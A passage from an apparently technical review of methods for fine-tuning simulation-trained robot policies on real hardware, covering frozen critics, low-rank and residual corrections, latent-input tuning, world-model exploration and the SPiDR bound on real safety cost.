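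Wu and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time on the banana task. Leaving out the real successes did the most harm, and the critic then gave lower values to real transitions. They suspect that it had learned to tell simulated data from real. All the simulated attempts were successes and many of the real ones were failures, so a critic that can tell the images apart can learn to give all real data low values. Zhou and colleagues observed the same undervaluing, but with a different cause. Without the proposals, learning was slow at first but caught up quickly.

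The results apply to fixed objects and backgrounds, and a person reset the objects and marked each success. The success rates are also hard to compare with those of Yin and colleagues, who chose tasks on which direct transfer failed. Here, the banana policy trained in simulation already succeeded about three times in four on the real arm.

### Whether to freeze the value function

In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared fine-tuning methods on two real robots. A UR5e arm inserted pegs and screwed in table legs, and a Unitree Go2 crossed memory foam and a Teflon-covered ramp. Standard reinforcement learning often collapsed during fine-tuning. Simulation-guided fine-tuning, which they tried only on the arm, did not collapse but learned slowly.

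SimDist takes the separation further. In simulation, it learns a world model and networks that predict reward and value. On the robot, a planner samples many short action sequences, uses the world model to predict where each would lead, and scores the sequences with the frozen reward and value networks. Fine-tuning changes only how the world model predicts the next state. The robot observes that state a moment later, so the training target is a measurement rather than another estimate of future reward.

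The world model at first predicted that the Go2's front foot would hold on the Teflon ramp. After fine-tuning, it predicted the slip, and its prediction error on a recording not used in training fell from 0.076 to 0.019. With 15 to 30 minutes of real data, SimDist typically scored about twice as high as the best competing method. However, SimDist depends on broad simulated experience. In simulated tests, peg insertion succeeded 90% of the time when the training data included mistakes and recoveries, but only 10% when it contained only expert behaviour.

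When Levy and colleagues also trained the value function on real data, the robot forgot its skill. Daneshmand and colleagues report the opposite for their quadruped policies: fine-tuning failed to converge when they froze the simulation-trained value function (the critic), because its estimates misled the actor. The two findings concern different algorithms and tasks, and no experiment here changes only which part is frozen. Freezing the value function plausibly works only if it ranks real states correctly and some other part of the system learns the real physics. Even then, Levy and colleagues acknowledge, performance stops improving once the frozen value function can no longer tell a good attempt from a better one.

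| Method | Value estimates on the robot | What learns from real data | Simulated data during fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| As and colleagues | Critic from simulation, which keeps learning | Critic, and slowly the actor | Optional, phased out over a few episodes |
| Yin and colleagues | Frozen value function, plus a new critic | Actor, new critic, model of the arm's motion | None |
| Wu and colleagues | New critic | New actor and new critic | A quarter of every batch |
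| Levy and colleagues | Frozen value function | Prediction of the next state | None |

The evidence is not enough to rank these methods, because none of the three alternatives was compared with the slow-actor recipe. A standard algorithm that collapsed in one of their tests might not have collapsed with the recipe. The recipe is the easiest to adopt, since it changes only a few settings of ordinary SAC.

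### What the same mechanism would mean for safety

In their fine-tuning experiments, As and colleagues judged their recipe by reward and report no count of falls or collisions. People handled the resets and the robots' safety. Reward is only a loose guide to safety. The car's reward, for instance, includes progress towards the goal, a parking bonus and penalties for strong or abrupt commands, but no penalty for hitting an obstacle. Stable learning in these experiments therefore means that the skill survived, but it is weak evidence that cautious behaviour did too.

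A CMDP method usually trains an additional critic to predict cost. None of these experiments included one, so the rest of this section is inference from the mechanism. An actor trained to keep cost low will drift towards actions whose cost the critic underestimates. If a posture was harmless in the simulator but makes the real robot slip, the critic will predict little or no cost for it. The policy may then use that posture more often until real falls correct the estimate, which happens one step at a time, as in the stumble above.

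A cost critic would probably learn more slowly than a reward critic, because a robot earns reward at almost every step but seldom falls. In the bound, q would be close to 1 for the dangerous states. With q = 0.999, 20 critic updates may remove as little as 2% of the error, so delaying the actor would give hardly any protection, and nearly all of it would have to come from the low learning rate.

Engineers would also need to rethink other parts of the recipe. Phasing out simulated data removes wrong physics, but it could also remove almost every example of a fall, so they might keep simulated failures in the cost critic's batches for longer than in the reward critic's. Warm-start data shows how often the original policy gets into trouble, but it is little help in predicting how often the policy that replaces it will. To be cautious, a cost critic would use the higher of two cost estimates,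 whereas SAC uses the lower of two reward estimates.

A failing reward critic soon becomes apparent because the robot earns less reward, but an underestimated cost could go unnoticed for longer. The robot might walk faster and earn more reward after every update while its margin against falling shrank, and the reward curve would show no problem until the robot fell.

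## Limiting what hardware training may change

The slow-actor recipe limits how fast fine-tuning changes a policy, but enough updates can still move any weight far from its value at the end of simulation training. Engineers can instead decide in advance what hardware data may change. They can freeze the weights trained in simulation and learn a compact correction to them, add a second network's output to the commands of a frozen policy, or adjust only one of the policy's inputs. Another approach lets all the weights change but confines random exploration to a learned model of the robot.

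### Low-rank corrections

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input x, a list of k numbers, by a matrix of weights W₀ to produce d outputs. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from the training of large language models, freezes W₀ and adds a trainable term:

output = W₀x + BAx

Here A has r rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and the rank r is a small whole number. With r = 1, A reduces the input to one number, and B spreads that number over the outputs in fixed proportions. The size of the correction therefore varies with the input, but the correction always lies along the same line. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, with A = (0, 0.5) and B = (2, −1). For the input (3, 4), Ax is 2 and the correction is (4, −2). For the input (3, 8), Ax is 4 and the correction is (8, −4).

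The saving in trainable weights is large. One layer of the humanoid policy that Huang and colleagues use has 512 inputs and 256 outputs:

| What training may change in this layer | Trainable weights | Share of the full layer |
|---|---|---|
| All of W₀ | 512 × 256 = 131,072 | 100% |
| A rank-8 correction | 8 × (512 + 256) = 6,144 | 4.7% |
| A rank-1 correction | 512 + 256 = 768 | 0.6% |

B usually starts at zero, so the robot initially behaves exactly like the simulated policy. After training, engineers can add BA to W₀, so the corrected policy runs as fast as the original. They can also delete the correction to restore the original policy. Because the corrections use little memory, a robot could store many of them. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes such a setup for simulated manipulation, with one base policy and a separately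 fine-tuned version for each new task.

Low rank restricts the direction of a change but not its size, since multiplying B by 1,000 leaves the rank at 1. *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning* derives a rank-dependent upper bound on how far fine-tuning can shift a policy's action probabilities. The derivation covers a simplified single-layer case, and the experiments use language models. On a robot, the learning rate and the number of updates still determine how large the correction becomes.

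### SLowRL

SLowRL, the method of Daneshmand and colleagues, applies a rank-1 correction to every layer of the actor and the critic. It trains these corrections with PPO while a safety filter watches the robot's tilt:

action = π(s) if pitch and roll are within their limits, and π_fallback(s) otherwise

Here π is the policy being trained. The fallback does not depend on the task, so the same one can protect the robot during a trot or a jump.

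Daneshmand and colleagues set the limits by hand because safe regions learned purely in simulation were often ineffective on the real system. The robot can measure its tilt directly, so a tilt limit does not depend on a simulated critic. However, the limit is the same on every floor, and a robot that can recover from a given tilt on carpet may fall from the same tilt on a wet surface.

The table gives the average number of failures (falls, collisions and joints forced past their limits) during fine-tuning.

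| Task | All weights, no fallback | All weights, with fallback | Rank-1 correction, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trot | 14.25 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Jump | 69 | 17.5 | 2 |

For jumping, the fallback alone removed about three quarters of the failures, and adding the rank-1 correction removed most of the rest. The table has no entry for a rank-1 correction without the fallback, so it does not show how many failures the low rank would prevent by itself.

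The zero for trotting needs caution because those runs were probably simulated and may have been few. An average of 14.25 implies at least four runs. If each method had exactly four, a true rate of up to about 0.75 failures per run would still be compatible with seeing none.

In the March 2026 version of the paper, the text and table disagree on some failure counts. The text gives under 20 failures in its comparison of full fine-tuning with and without the safety measures, but the table gives 69 for jumping. The discussion also refers to a "zero-failure rate" during training, but the average for jumping is 2.

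The paper's main claim about speed, a 46.5% reduction in fine-tuning time, comes from sim-to-sim tests. Daneshmand and colleagues moved policies from Isaac Lab to another simulator, MuJoCo, and measured how long each method took to restore the policies' original performance. SLowRL took 38% less time than full fine-tuning for trotting and 55% less for jumping, an average of 46.5%. The researchers attribute the speedup to fewer restarts after falls. But full fine-tuning learned at almost the same pace with and without the safety measures, so the low rank probably accounts for more of the speedup than the fallback does.

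The robot's commands also became smoother. During fine-tuning for the trot, SLowRL cut the change in command between consecutive time steps by 88.9%, while full fine-tuning cut it by 38.9%. For the jump, the reductions were 35.7% and 5.7%. Abrupt commands strain motors and gears, so a similar reduction on hardware would help the robot last longer.

A higher rank did not help. Daneshmand and colleagues tried ranks of 1, 2, 4 and 8 for 75 minutes each, and rank 1 did best. They chose 75 minutes because rank 1 took that long to regain the simulated performance, which favours rank 1, but the higher ranks were still no better after 230 minutes. Since a higher-rank correction can represent any rank-1 correction, training at the higher ranks must have failed to find a good correction that was available. Daneshmand and colleagues suggest that the extra weights amplified noise in the updates. They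 kept all other settings the same, so the higher ranks might have done better with a learning rate chosen for them.

Correcting every layer worked better than correcting only the output layer or only the first and last layers. The critic also has to adapt, because a frozen critic gives the actor inaccurate feedback. When Daneshmand and colleagues corrected only the actor, the critic's loss stayed at 0.2, compared with 0.007 when they corrected both.

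SLowRL fine-tuned only the jump on the physical Go2. In 60 minutes, it raised the average reward from −19 to −7, while full fine-tuning with the same safety measures levelled off near −15. Foot-contact timing became 9% more consistent. This is good evidence that a rank-1 correction can improve one skill on a real robot, but it does not show that engineers must restrict how the weights change. As and colleagues let all the weights change and updated the actor more slowly instead. No experiment here compares the two methods on the same robot.

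Using a fallback with PPO can also bias the policy update, a problem that *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) addresses. PPO judges the learning policy's actions by the rewards that follow, but once the fallback takes over, those rewards no longer come from the learning policy alone. The standard correction weights each action by how likely each policy was to choose it. This doesn't work when the fallback is deterministic, because a policy that always chooses the same action in the same state has no spread of probabilities to compare. SafeExplorer's update uses action probabilities only for steps inside the safe region. It also trains the policy to copy the fallback's actions, but only from successful recoveries.

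Mila's page for the first author, Elham Daneshmand, includes an abstract that reports 233, 48 and 26 times fewer falls than standard PPO on three simulated robots. Standard PPO presumably ran without a fallback, so much of this difference may come from the fallback rather than the new update. The page also includes a revised abstract for SLowRL, which now describes it as a method for continual fine-tuning and keeps the rank-1 corrections to both networks.

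### Residual policies

A residual policy is a second network whose output is added to the commands of the frozen policy:

action = π_sim(s) + π_res(s)

If π_res starts at zero, the robot begins with the behaviour it learned in simulation. Engineers can also cap π_res, which, unlike restricting updates to low rank, guarantees a limit on how far training can change the robot's commands. With a cap of 0.05 rad (about 3 degrees), no update can move a joint's target further than that from the command the simulated policy would give in the same state.

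A cap on the correction limits how much hardware training can change each command, but many small changes in the same direction can still take the robot into states where the frozen, simulation-trained policy outputs bad commands. A tight cap can also leave the correction too weak. If a loaded joint stops 5 degrees short of its target and the cap is 3 degrees, raising the target by the full 3 degrees may not close the gap.

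A residual policy changes the commands without changing how the original network processes its inputs. Daneshmand and colleagues compared SLowRL with a residual policy and found that the residual policy had difficulty correcting errors that arose inside the network. In a test on a real humanoid, a residual policy also performed worse than a method that adjusts an input instead.

### Adjusting an input while a robot arm helps

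Hu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robot Trains Robot*, fine-tuned the walk of ToddlerBot, a humanoid 56 cm tall that weighs 3.4 kg. They gave the policy an extra input z, a *latent* vector that describes the physics of the robot. Training has three stages:

1. In 1,000 randomized simulators, an encoder network turns each simulator's friction, damping, masses and other constants into a vector z. The policy learns to walk differently depending on z.
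2. The actor's weights stay fixed while PPO searches for a single z that works well on average across all the simulators.
3. On the robot, PPO adjusts z further, starting from that value. The actor's weights still stay fixed, but a new critic learns from scratch, because the simulated critic used information that the robot cannot measure.

In each layer of the actor, z determines a scale γ and a shift β for every internal value h:

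h ← γ(z) · h + β(z)

One vector can therefore change the whole gait. Here z has 1,024 entries, more than the 768 weights of the rank-1 correction above, although descriptions of such methods often call it low-dimensional. PPO still has far less to adjust than if it trained the full network. The encoder produced vectors only for the physics used in simulation. The search on the robot does not keep z close to those vectors, so z could drift to values the policy was never trained with.

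The method only works if the policy learns to use z. When the layers that apply z learned too slowly, the policy performed about as well with z set to zero as with the correct value, so adjusting z on the robot would have achieved little. When those layers learned too fast, training became unstable.

A UR5 robot arm protects and assists the humanoid during practice. Four elastic ropes run from the arm to the robot's shoulders, and a sensor measures the pull. The arm yields horizontally, so the robot can move while the ropes help keep it upright. The arm lowers by 2 cm over 50,000 steps, which reduces its support almost to zero. If the torso tilts too far or the sensor detects a strong sideways or forward pull, the arm lifts the robot and resets it.

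The robot walks on a treadmill that adjusts its speed to the robot's posture and the pull on the ropes. The treadmill's speed v then serves as a measure of walking speed:

reward = exp(−100 · (v − v_target)²)

With a target of 0.15 m/s, a speed of 0.10 m/s earns 0.78 and standing still earns 0.11.

After 20 minutes of practice, the robot walked about twice as fast as it had without fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues then compared several policies on the treadmill at a fixed 0.15 m/s, with three training runs for each fine-tuning method. Lower values are better in every column.

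| What changed on hardware | Torso pitch | Torso roll | Vertical force at the arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary policy) | 5.8° | 7.1° | 3.4 N |
| An added residual policy | 5.5° | 5.8° | 2.3 N |
| Nothing (policy with z) | 3.7° | 6.3° | 3.7 N |
| The input z | 3.0° | 5.3° | 1.0 N |

The robot weighs about 33 N, so adjusting z reduced the force at the arm from 11% of the robot's weight to 3%. The residual policy reduced the force less. The pitch figures are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the robot already leaned less under the policy with z than under the ordinary one before any training on hardware, and the results varied widely between runs. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of the ordinary policy, its performance improved at first and then collapsed.

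They also tried a policy that estimates z from the robot's recent movements, an established approach called rapid motor adaptation. It walked on the real robot, but it leaned forward by about 12 degrees and the arm often had to catch it. Adjusting z by trial and error worked better here, although unlike the estimator, it requires practice on the robot.

When the arm stayed high throughout training, the robot leaned on the ropes, so its reward rose quickly but its performance collapsed once the arm was lowered for the test. When the arm started low, the robot fell often and collected poor data. Starting with the arm high and lowering it gradually avoided both problems. A policy can come to depend on any protective device, so engineers have to withdraw the support by the end of training or test the robot without it.

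ToddlerBot is light enough for one small robot arm to hold. For full-size humanoids, Hu and colleagues propose an industrial arm or a crane with force sensing, but they have not built such a system.

### Exploring inside a world model

Fine-tuning usually involves random actions, which can easily make a humanoid fall when it is balancing on one foot. In Huang and colleagues' method, LIFT, the physical robot always executes the mean of the policy's action distribution, and random actions are tried only in a world model.

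The model combines the standard equations of motion with a neural network:

M(q) · q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) = τ_motor + τ_net(s, a)

Here q, q̇ and q̈ are the positions, speeds and accelerations of the robot's body and joints. M, C and G describe its inertia, the forces that arise from its motion, and gravity, and τ_net is the network's estimate of contact and friction. Fine-tuning repeats a cycle:

1. The robot runs the current policy without added noise and records its transitions.
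2. The world model trains on the recordings.
3. Starting from recorded states, the policy tries random variations of its actions inside the model, for up to 20 steps at a time, or 0.4 seconds.
4. SAC updates the actor and critic, using the imagined transitions along with the real ones, and the robot runs the new policy.

An imagined run stops when the body's height, tilt or speed, or the motion of a joint, leaves preset bounds. Keeping runs short limits how much the model's errors build up. The network also estimates its own uncertainty, and training raises this estimate in unfamiliar states. Too much randomness drove the policy into those uncertain states and made learning unstable.

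Most of the results come from sim-to-sim tests, in which Huang and colleagues pre-trained a Booster T1 humanoid in MuJoCo and fine-tuned it in another simulator, Brax. Pre-training covered speeds of up to 1 m/s. With LIFT, the robot learned to walk steadily at target speeds of up to 1.5 m/s within 40,000 steps, which would take about 13 minutes on a robot. Ordinary SAC, which has no world model, diverged quickly when the robot acted without noise. PPO performed reasonably at first but later collapsed. One explanation is that noise-free data rarely includes the results of slightly different actions.

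The equations of motion were essential for fine-tuning. When Huang and colleagues replaced the model with a group of ordinary neural networks trained on the same data, the networks predicted impossible motions in response to random actions, such as implausible body heights, and fine-tuning failed. The robot still learned when the model was not pre-trained, but more slowly.

They also ran a small test on a real Booster T1. They removed most of the penalties on energy use from the pre-training reward, which produced a policy that still worked in Brax but failed on the robot. After 80 to 590 seconds of real data, the robot stood more upright, walked more smoothly and held its forward speed better. Results improved in all three training runs. Collecting and processing the data took several hours because the robot waited during each update and needed frequent battery changes. The method also relied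 on a motion-capture system to measure body height.

LIFT removes one source of dangerous actions, the added noise, but it does not restrict how far the policy's weights can change, so the mean action can still be dangerous after a bad update. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this risk. They ended an episode when measurements crossed preset limits, and an operator could also stop the robot remotely. The joints then switched to a damping mode that resists movement.

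### When a small correction is enough

Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that skills learned in simulation are largely correct and need only a simple realignment on the robot. The hardware results fit this conclusion, but they come from favourable cases. The Go2 repeated one jump, ToddlerBot walked on a treadmill, and the Booster T1 walked within the range of a motion-capture system.

A small correction is more likely to work when the robot's motion is repetitive. A robot walking on flat ground passes through similar states with every stride, so the correction only has to be right for a narrow range of states. It also helps if the mismatch between simulation and hardware is always in the same direction, as it is when one joint has more friction than its simulated copy.

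Correcting a simple physical fault exactly can require a high-rank change to the weights. Suppose the last layer of a policy sets the torque of 12 motors. If one motor delivers 20% less torque than in the simulator, the policy has to multiply that motor's command by 1.25. This changes one row of W₀, which a rank-1 correction can do exactly. If all 12 motors are 20% weaker, perhaps because the battery is low, every row has to be multiplied by 1.25. The exact correction is 0.25 W₀, which has the same rank as W₀ and usually needs r = 12. A rank-1 correction may still be good enough, since the robot can walk without restoring every torque exactly and the other layers can also adapt. Its success in one task therefore does not prove that the physical mismatch was small or simple.

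New terrain is harder because the right correction changes from step to step. On stairs, one foot may land flat while another catches an edge. Daneshmand and colleagues tested SLowRL only on flat ground with moderate disturbances, and they expect that stairs or debris may require a higher rank.

Damage may require a different gait. If a knee motor fails completely, scaling its command will not help, and the other legs have to carry the load. A capped residual may be too weak to change the gait. The latent input selects among gaits learned with intact robots whose friction and damping varied between half and twice the normal value, so it may have no suitable gait for a dead motor. LIFT can change the whole policy, but a bent leg would invalidate the equations its world model relies on. None of the hardware tests included damage, so these limits are predictions from how the methods work.

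Sometimes simulation provides no useful skill for hardware training to correct. Hu and colleagues also taught ToddlerBot to swing back and forth while hanging from the ropes. The ropes' movement is hard to simulate, so they trained this skill from scratch on the robot in 15 minutes. This was practical because a light robot hanging from an arm can hardly hurt itself, whereas a full-size humanoid learning to climb stairs could.

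For safety, how fine-tuning changes the robot's behavior matters more than how many weights it changes. Suppose a foot slips if it pushes sideways with more than 65 N, and the simulated gait needs 60 N. A small correction to the commands that makes the robot push 10% harder raises the force to 66 N, and the foot slips.

A rank-1 correction or a new value of z also applies in every state, including those that never occurred during fine-tuning. A correction learned from an hour of jumping could change how the robot reacts to a shove, even if nobody shoved it during that hour, and this change would not show up in the reward for jumping.

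## Whether a safety constraint met in simulation holds on the robot

In zero-shot transfer, the policy has not been trained on any real data before its first run on the robot, so simulated training alone must ensure that it respects limits on collisions or joint positions. SPiDR (As et al., 2025) studies this case. The policy may train in any number of simulators, but its expected cost on the real robot must stay within the budget from the first run.

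### Why the simulated cost can be too low

The obvious approach is to put domain randomization into the CMDP. The policy then maximizes its average reward across the simulators, subject to

E_{ξ∼μ}[ J_c(π; ξ) ] ≤ d

where J_c(π; ξ) is the expected discounted cost in simulator ξ, and μ and d are the randomization distribution and the budget, as before.

A policy can meet a safety constraint on average in simulation and still violate it on the robot. Suppose a policy has a safety cost of 2 on floors with good grip and 14 on slippery ones, and half the simulated floors are slippery. The average is 8, within a budget of 10. But if the real robot's floor is slippery, its cost is 14.

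Averaging is not the only cause. As and colleagues construct a small example in which all the simulators are identical, so the average hides nothing. A robot chooses once between two actions. Either action can lead to a state that brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, or to a state that brings neither. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a budget of 5.4, one version of the example looks like this:

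| Action | Chance of the costly state, simulated | Chance, real | Expected cost, simulated | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.6 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 6.3 |
| Careful | 0.5 | 0.6 | 4.5 | 5.4 |

The bold action earns more reward and just meets the safety budget in simulation, so the trained policy takes it and exceeds the budget on the real robot. A more accurate simulator reduces the excess but does not remove it.

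The example depends on a budget that exactly equals the simulated cost of the bold action, and some slack would have absorbed the error. But when riskier behaviour earns more reward, constrained training tends to use up the whole budget, which leaves no slack for errors in the simulator. Training also favours behaviour whose cost the simulators underestimate, because that behaviour earns reward while using little of the budget.

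### A bound on the real cost

The SPiDR paper limits how far the real cost can exceed the simulated one:

J_c(π; real) ≤ E_ξ[ J_c(π; ξ) ] + E_ξ E_{(s,a)∼w_ξ}[ γL/(1−γ) · D_ξ(s, a) ]

- D_ξ(s, a) is the distance between the simulated and the real dynamics. Simulator and robot start from the same state s and take the same action a, and D compares their next states. Formally it is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution of next states into the other. If each side always produces a single next state, D is simply the distance between those two states.
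- L measures how steeply the real robot's expected future cost changes with its state. If L is 2, moving the state by 0.1 changes the expected future cost by at most 0.2.
- w_ξ is the normalized discounted occupancy, the share of its time that the policy spends in each state and action in simulator ξ, with early steps counting for more. The shares add up to 1, so the second term contains an average error per step.
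- γ/(1−γ) turns that average error into a total for the whole run.

Take a simulated cost of 8, a budget of 10, L = 2 and an average distance of 0.05.

| Discount factor γ | Error term | Bound on the real cost | Largest average distance that keeps the bound within budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 × 0.05 = 0.9 | 8.9 | 0.111 |
| 0.99 | 198 × 0.05 = 9.9 | 17.9 | 0.010 |

With the same simulator, the real robot is guaranteed to stay within its budget when γ = 0.9 but not when γ = 0.99, although its real cost may still be below 10. Restoring the guarantee at γ = 0.99 would require a simulator about five times as accurate. Lowering the discount factor to 0.9 does not solve the problem, because at 50 steps a second the constraint would then cover only about the next fifth of a second, and a stumble takes longer than that to become a fall.

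The table even flatters the longer horizon, because L would hardly stay at 2. Future cost can differ more between two states when it covers 100 steps instead of 10. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, use a related bound that has no L and therefore shows the full effect of the horizon:

| J_c(real) − J_c(simulated) | ≤ c_max/(1−γ) · ( ε₀ + γ·ε_T/(1−γ) )

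Here c_max is the highest possible cost of one step, ε₀ is the mismatch in starting states, and ε_T is the average share of next-state probability that the simulator puts in the wrong place. With c_max = 1, identical starting states and an ε_T of only 1%, the real and simulated total discounted costs can differ by up to 0.9 at γ = 0.9 and up to 99 at γ = 0.99. In the second case the highest possible total is 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. The SPiDR bound does not account for ε₀ because it assumes the same starting states in simulation and on the robot.

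L can also be very large. When a robot is close to tipping over, a shift of a few millimetres can determine whether it recovers or falls, so the robot's expected future cost changes abruptly. As and colleagues assume that L is finite, but engineers can't estimate L or D without data from the real robot.

### Turning disagreement into cost

SPiDR replaces the unknown error with a quantity that simulation can provide. It asks how much several simulators disagree about what happens next. Each simulated control step works as follows:

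1. The policy chooses an action, and the simulator running the episode computes the next state, the reward and the cost.
2. A further n simulators, each with its own random physical values, compute the next state from the same starting state and action.
3. For each component of the state, such as a joint angle or a speed, the program computes the variance of the n predictions. It adds these variances to get v(s, a).
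4. It records the cost as c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a), where λ is a weight that the engineers choose.
5. The episode continues from the next state computed in step 1.

An ordinary CMDP algorithm then trains the policy on the raised costs, with the same budget as before.

Suppose four simulators predict a robot's forward speed after the next step. For a gentle stride, they predict 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 m/s, a variance of 0.005. For a hard push-off, they predict 0.2, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.8 m/s, a variance of 0.34. Multiplying the variances by λ = 2 gives penalties of 0.01 for the stride and 0.68 for the push-off. If the penalty for a real violation is 1, the push-off is penalized about two thirds as much as a violation, even when nothing goes wrong in the simulator.

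As and colleagues mapped the disagreement for a simulated cart that swings up a pole and balances it. The disagreement generally rose with the strength of the motor command. Whenever the motor was pushing, the disagreement was greatest with the pole nearly upright, where a small difference determines which way the pole falls.

The bound implies a penalty of γL · D at each step, because summing the discounted steps already supplies the factor 1/(1−γ). The paper's formula for the raised cost also includes that factor in each step's penalty, which makes the penalty 100 times as large at γ = 0.99. The guarantee still holds, since a larger penalty only makes the policy more cautious. The experiments are unaffected because they use λ · v as the penalty, with λ chosen by trial.

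To choose λ, the researchers record the typical size of v in simulation and pick a range of weights that makes the penalty about as large as the ordinary cost. They then test policies on the real robot, starting with the largest λ and lowering it until the real cost comes close to the budget. Only the first run is strictly zero-shot. It is safe if the first λ is large enough, which depends on how well the engineers know their simulator's accuracy. The later runs use hardware data to recover performance, and each brings the robot closer to its limit.

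### The race car and the Go1

To test SPiDR on a remote-controlled race car and a Unitree Go1, As and colleagues trained policies for each method entirely in simulation, using five random seeds. They then gave each policy five trials on the car or ten on the Go1.

The car had to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. While it was touching an obstacle, it incurred a cost equal to its kinetic energy, so faster crashes counted for more. It also incurred a cost of 1 for every step outside the arena. The Go1 followed random commands to walk and turn, at up to 0.45 m/s forwards. It incurred a cost of 1 for every step in which any joint was in the outer quarter of its range, because its legs can hit each other before a joint reaches its mechanical limit. The researchers chose this constraint partly because the robot measures its joint angles accurately, so they could trust the count on hardware.

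Policies trained with plain domain randomization met the budget in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on both real machines. The SPiDR policies stayed within budget on both. Repeating the Go1 experiment with PPO instead of SAC gave the same result.

The extra caution did little to reduce reward. On the car, SPiDR earned more reward than plain randomization because its slower driving kept it from overshooting the goal. On the Go1, reward fell by a similar amount from simulation to hardware under both methods.

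The researchers also tested a competing method, RAMU, on the Go1. Queeney and Benosman (2023) proposed RAMU in *Risk-Averse Model Uncertainty for Distributionally Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It trains in a single simulator and gives extra weight to bad outcomes. With RAMU, the robot followed the commands in 12% of trials (standard error 4.8 percentage points) and fell in the rest. With SPiDR, it completed every trial without a fall. The comparison is uneven because RAMU ran with its default settings and without domain randomization, which As and colleagues suspect is the main reason it failed. They suggest combining RAMU with randomization but did not try it.

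Two simpler remedies failed in the car experiments. One was to train with a lower budget so that the real cost would stay below the original one. Budgets of 7.5 and 0 in simulation reduced the real cost but did not bring it within the original budget, and with a budget of 0 the algorithm could not find a policy that met the constraint even in simulation. A lower budget also requires the same extra caution in every state, including those that the simulator predicts well. The other remedy was to randomize more widely. In a simulated version of the task, the researchers widened the throttle parameter's range from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9, but the car still exceeded its budget in the test environment.

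SPiDR does not need many simulators. On three simulated tasks, the researchers varied the number of simulators from 1 to 128. Using one amounts to plain randomization, because a single prediction has no variance. With eight or more, the policies met the constraint on all three tasks, and adding more had little effect on reward. With up to 32 simulators, training took only slightly longer than plain randomization. The penalty also works for a policy whose only input is camera images, because the program can compute the disagreement from the simulator's exact state. On a camera-based version of the cart-and-pole task, training took 33 minutes with the penalty and 30 without.

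The hardware results are strong for the two constraints tested, but they do not rule out rare failures. Even if the Go1 completed 50 independent trials without falling, its true fall rate could be as high as about 6% per trial. Trials that share a policy are not fully independent, which increases the uncertainty. The researchers also used hardware results to choose λ, so new trials with λ fixed in advance would be a stricter test. The Go1's constraint applies to joint positions, so meeting it does not show that the robot can stay within a limit on falls or contact with people.

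### When all the simulators are wrong in the same way

SPiDR proves that a policy that meets the budget with the penalty included also meets it on the real robot, provided the penalty is at least as large as the true error term for every state and action. Disagreement between simulators is only a substitute for that error and can be far smaller than it.

If a robot walks on a floor with a loose doormat that none of its four simulators includes, they might predict that a foot will swing forward by 9, 10, 10 and 11 cm. These predictions nearly agree, so the penalty for disagreement is tiny, even though the mat catches the real foot after 2 cm.

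As and colleagues give conditions under which disagreement does limit the error. With high probability,

max_ξ D_ξ(s, a) ≤ C₁ · v(s, a) + C₂ · ε + √(C₃/n) + C₄/n

The last two terms shrink as n grows, but the term with ε does not. The value ε bounds the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the real robot's behaviour from the mixture of all the randomized simulators. This divergence is infinite if the robot can reach a next state that has zero probability in every simulator. The doormat makes such a state reachable, so no finite ε satisfies the assumption, and running more simulators without a doormat does not help.

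The constant C₁ depends on another assumption. D is a distance, but the variance v is a squared distance, so v shrinks much faster as the simulators agree more closely. If their predictions differ by about 0.1, v is around 0.01, and if they differ by 0.001, v is around 0.000001. To limit D using v, the proof assumes that the average spread of the predictions never falls below some minimum c₃, which gives C₁ = 2/c₃. Lowering that minimum from 0.1 to 0.001 raises C₁ from 20 to 2,000, and a penalty with that weight could stop the robot from doing anything useful. The researchers argue that noise in real systems keeps the spread above zero. The proof also treats the set of possible states as finite, although a robot's joint angles vary continuously.

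One of their experiments shows that SPiDR can work even when every training simulator leaves out the same physical effect. They trained the race car on a simplified vehicle model that ignores the interaction between tyre and ground, then tested it in another simulator that included tyre forces and detailed motor dynamics. The training cars could differ in throttle strength, but none could slide. SPiDR kept the car within its budget, while the other three methods in the comparison (training in one simulator, plain randomization and RAMU) did not.

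A plausible explanation is that the simulators' predictions differed in the same situations where the missing effect mattered. Simulated cars with different throttle strengths move apart most when the policy accelerates hard, which also makes tyres slide. A penalty on these differences therefore slows the car, so it seldom slides. The researchers did not test this explanation, but it fits their observation that SPiDR's policies drove the real car more slowly. It also suggests that the method would fail when a missing effect matters in situations where the simulators' predictions closely match, such as when a doormat catches a robot's foot during a slow walk.

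Tests on six simulated tasks support the same conclusion as the race-car test. As and colleagues made each test environment differ from the training simulators in ways that training had not covered. For a four-legged robot, for example, they kept ground friction fixed during training and lowered it in the tests. SPiDR met the constraint on all six tasks, while plain randomization failed on all six. They also compared the average penalty with the amount by which the training simulators had underestimated the cost. The penalty was larger on every task, though only slightly for a walking humanoid. This comparison requires cost measurements from the test environment, so engineers cannot make it before the robot's first run. Because it uses averages, it can also miss states in which the penalty was too small.

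In 2026, Tangri and Calliess reran SPiDR as a baseline for their own method on three simulated tasks, with 20 seeds each and training simulators they had deliberately made too optimistic. SPiDR met the safety constraint on all three tasks but earned less reward than their method, which tests each new policy on data from the target environment before using it. The reward comparison favours their method because it could use up to 10 million steps of that data, while SPiDR's training used none. SPiDR's safety result dep<br>ends partly on tuning, because they adjusted its penalty to each target environment. The rerun therefore supports the claim that a disagreement penalty works once its weight is right, but it does not show how to find that weight without access to the robot.

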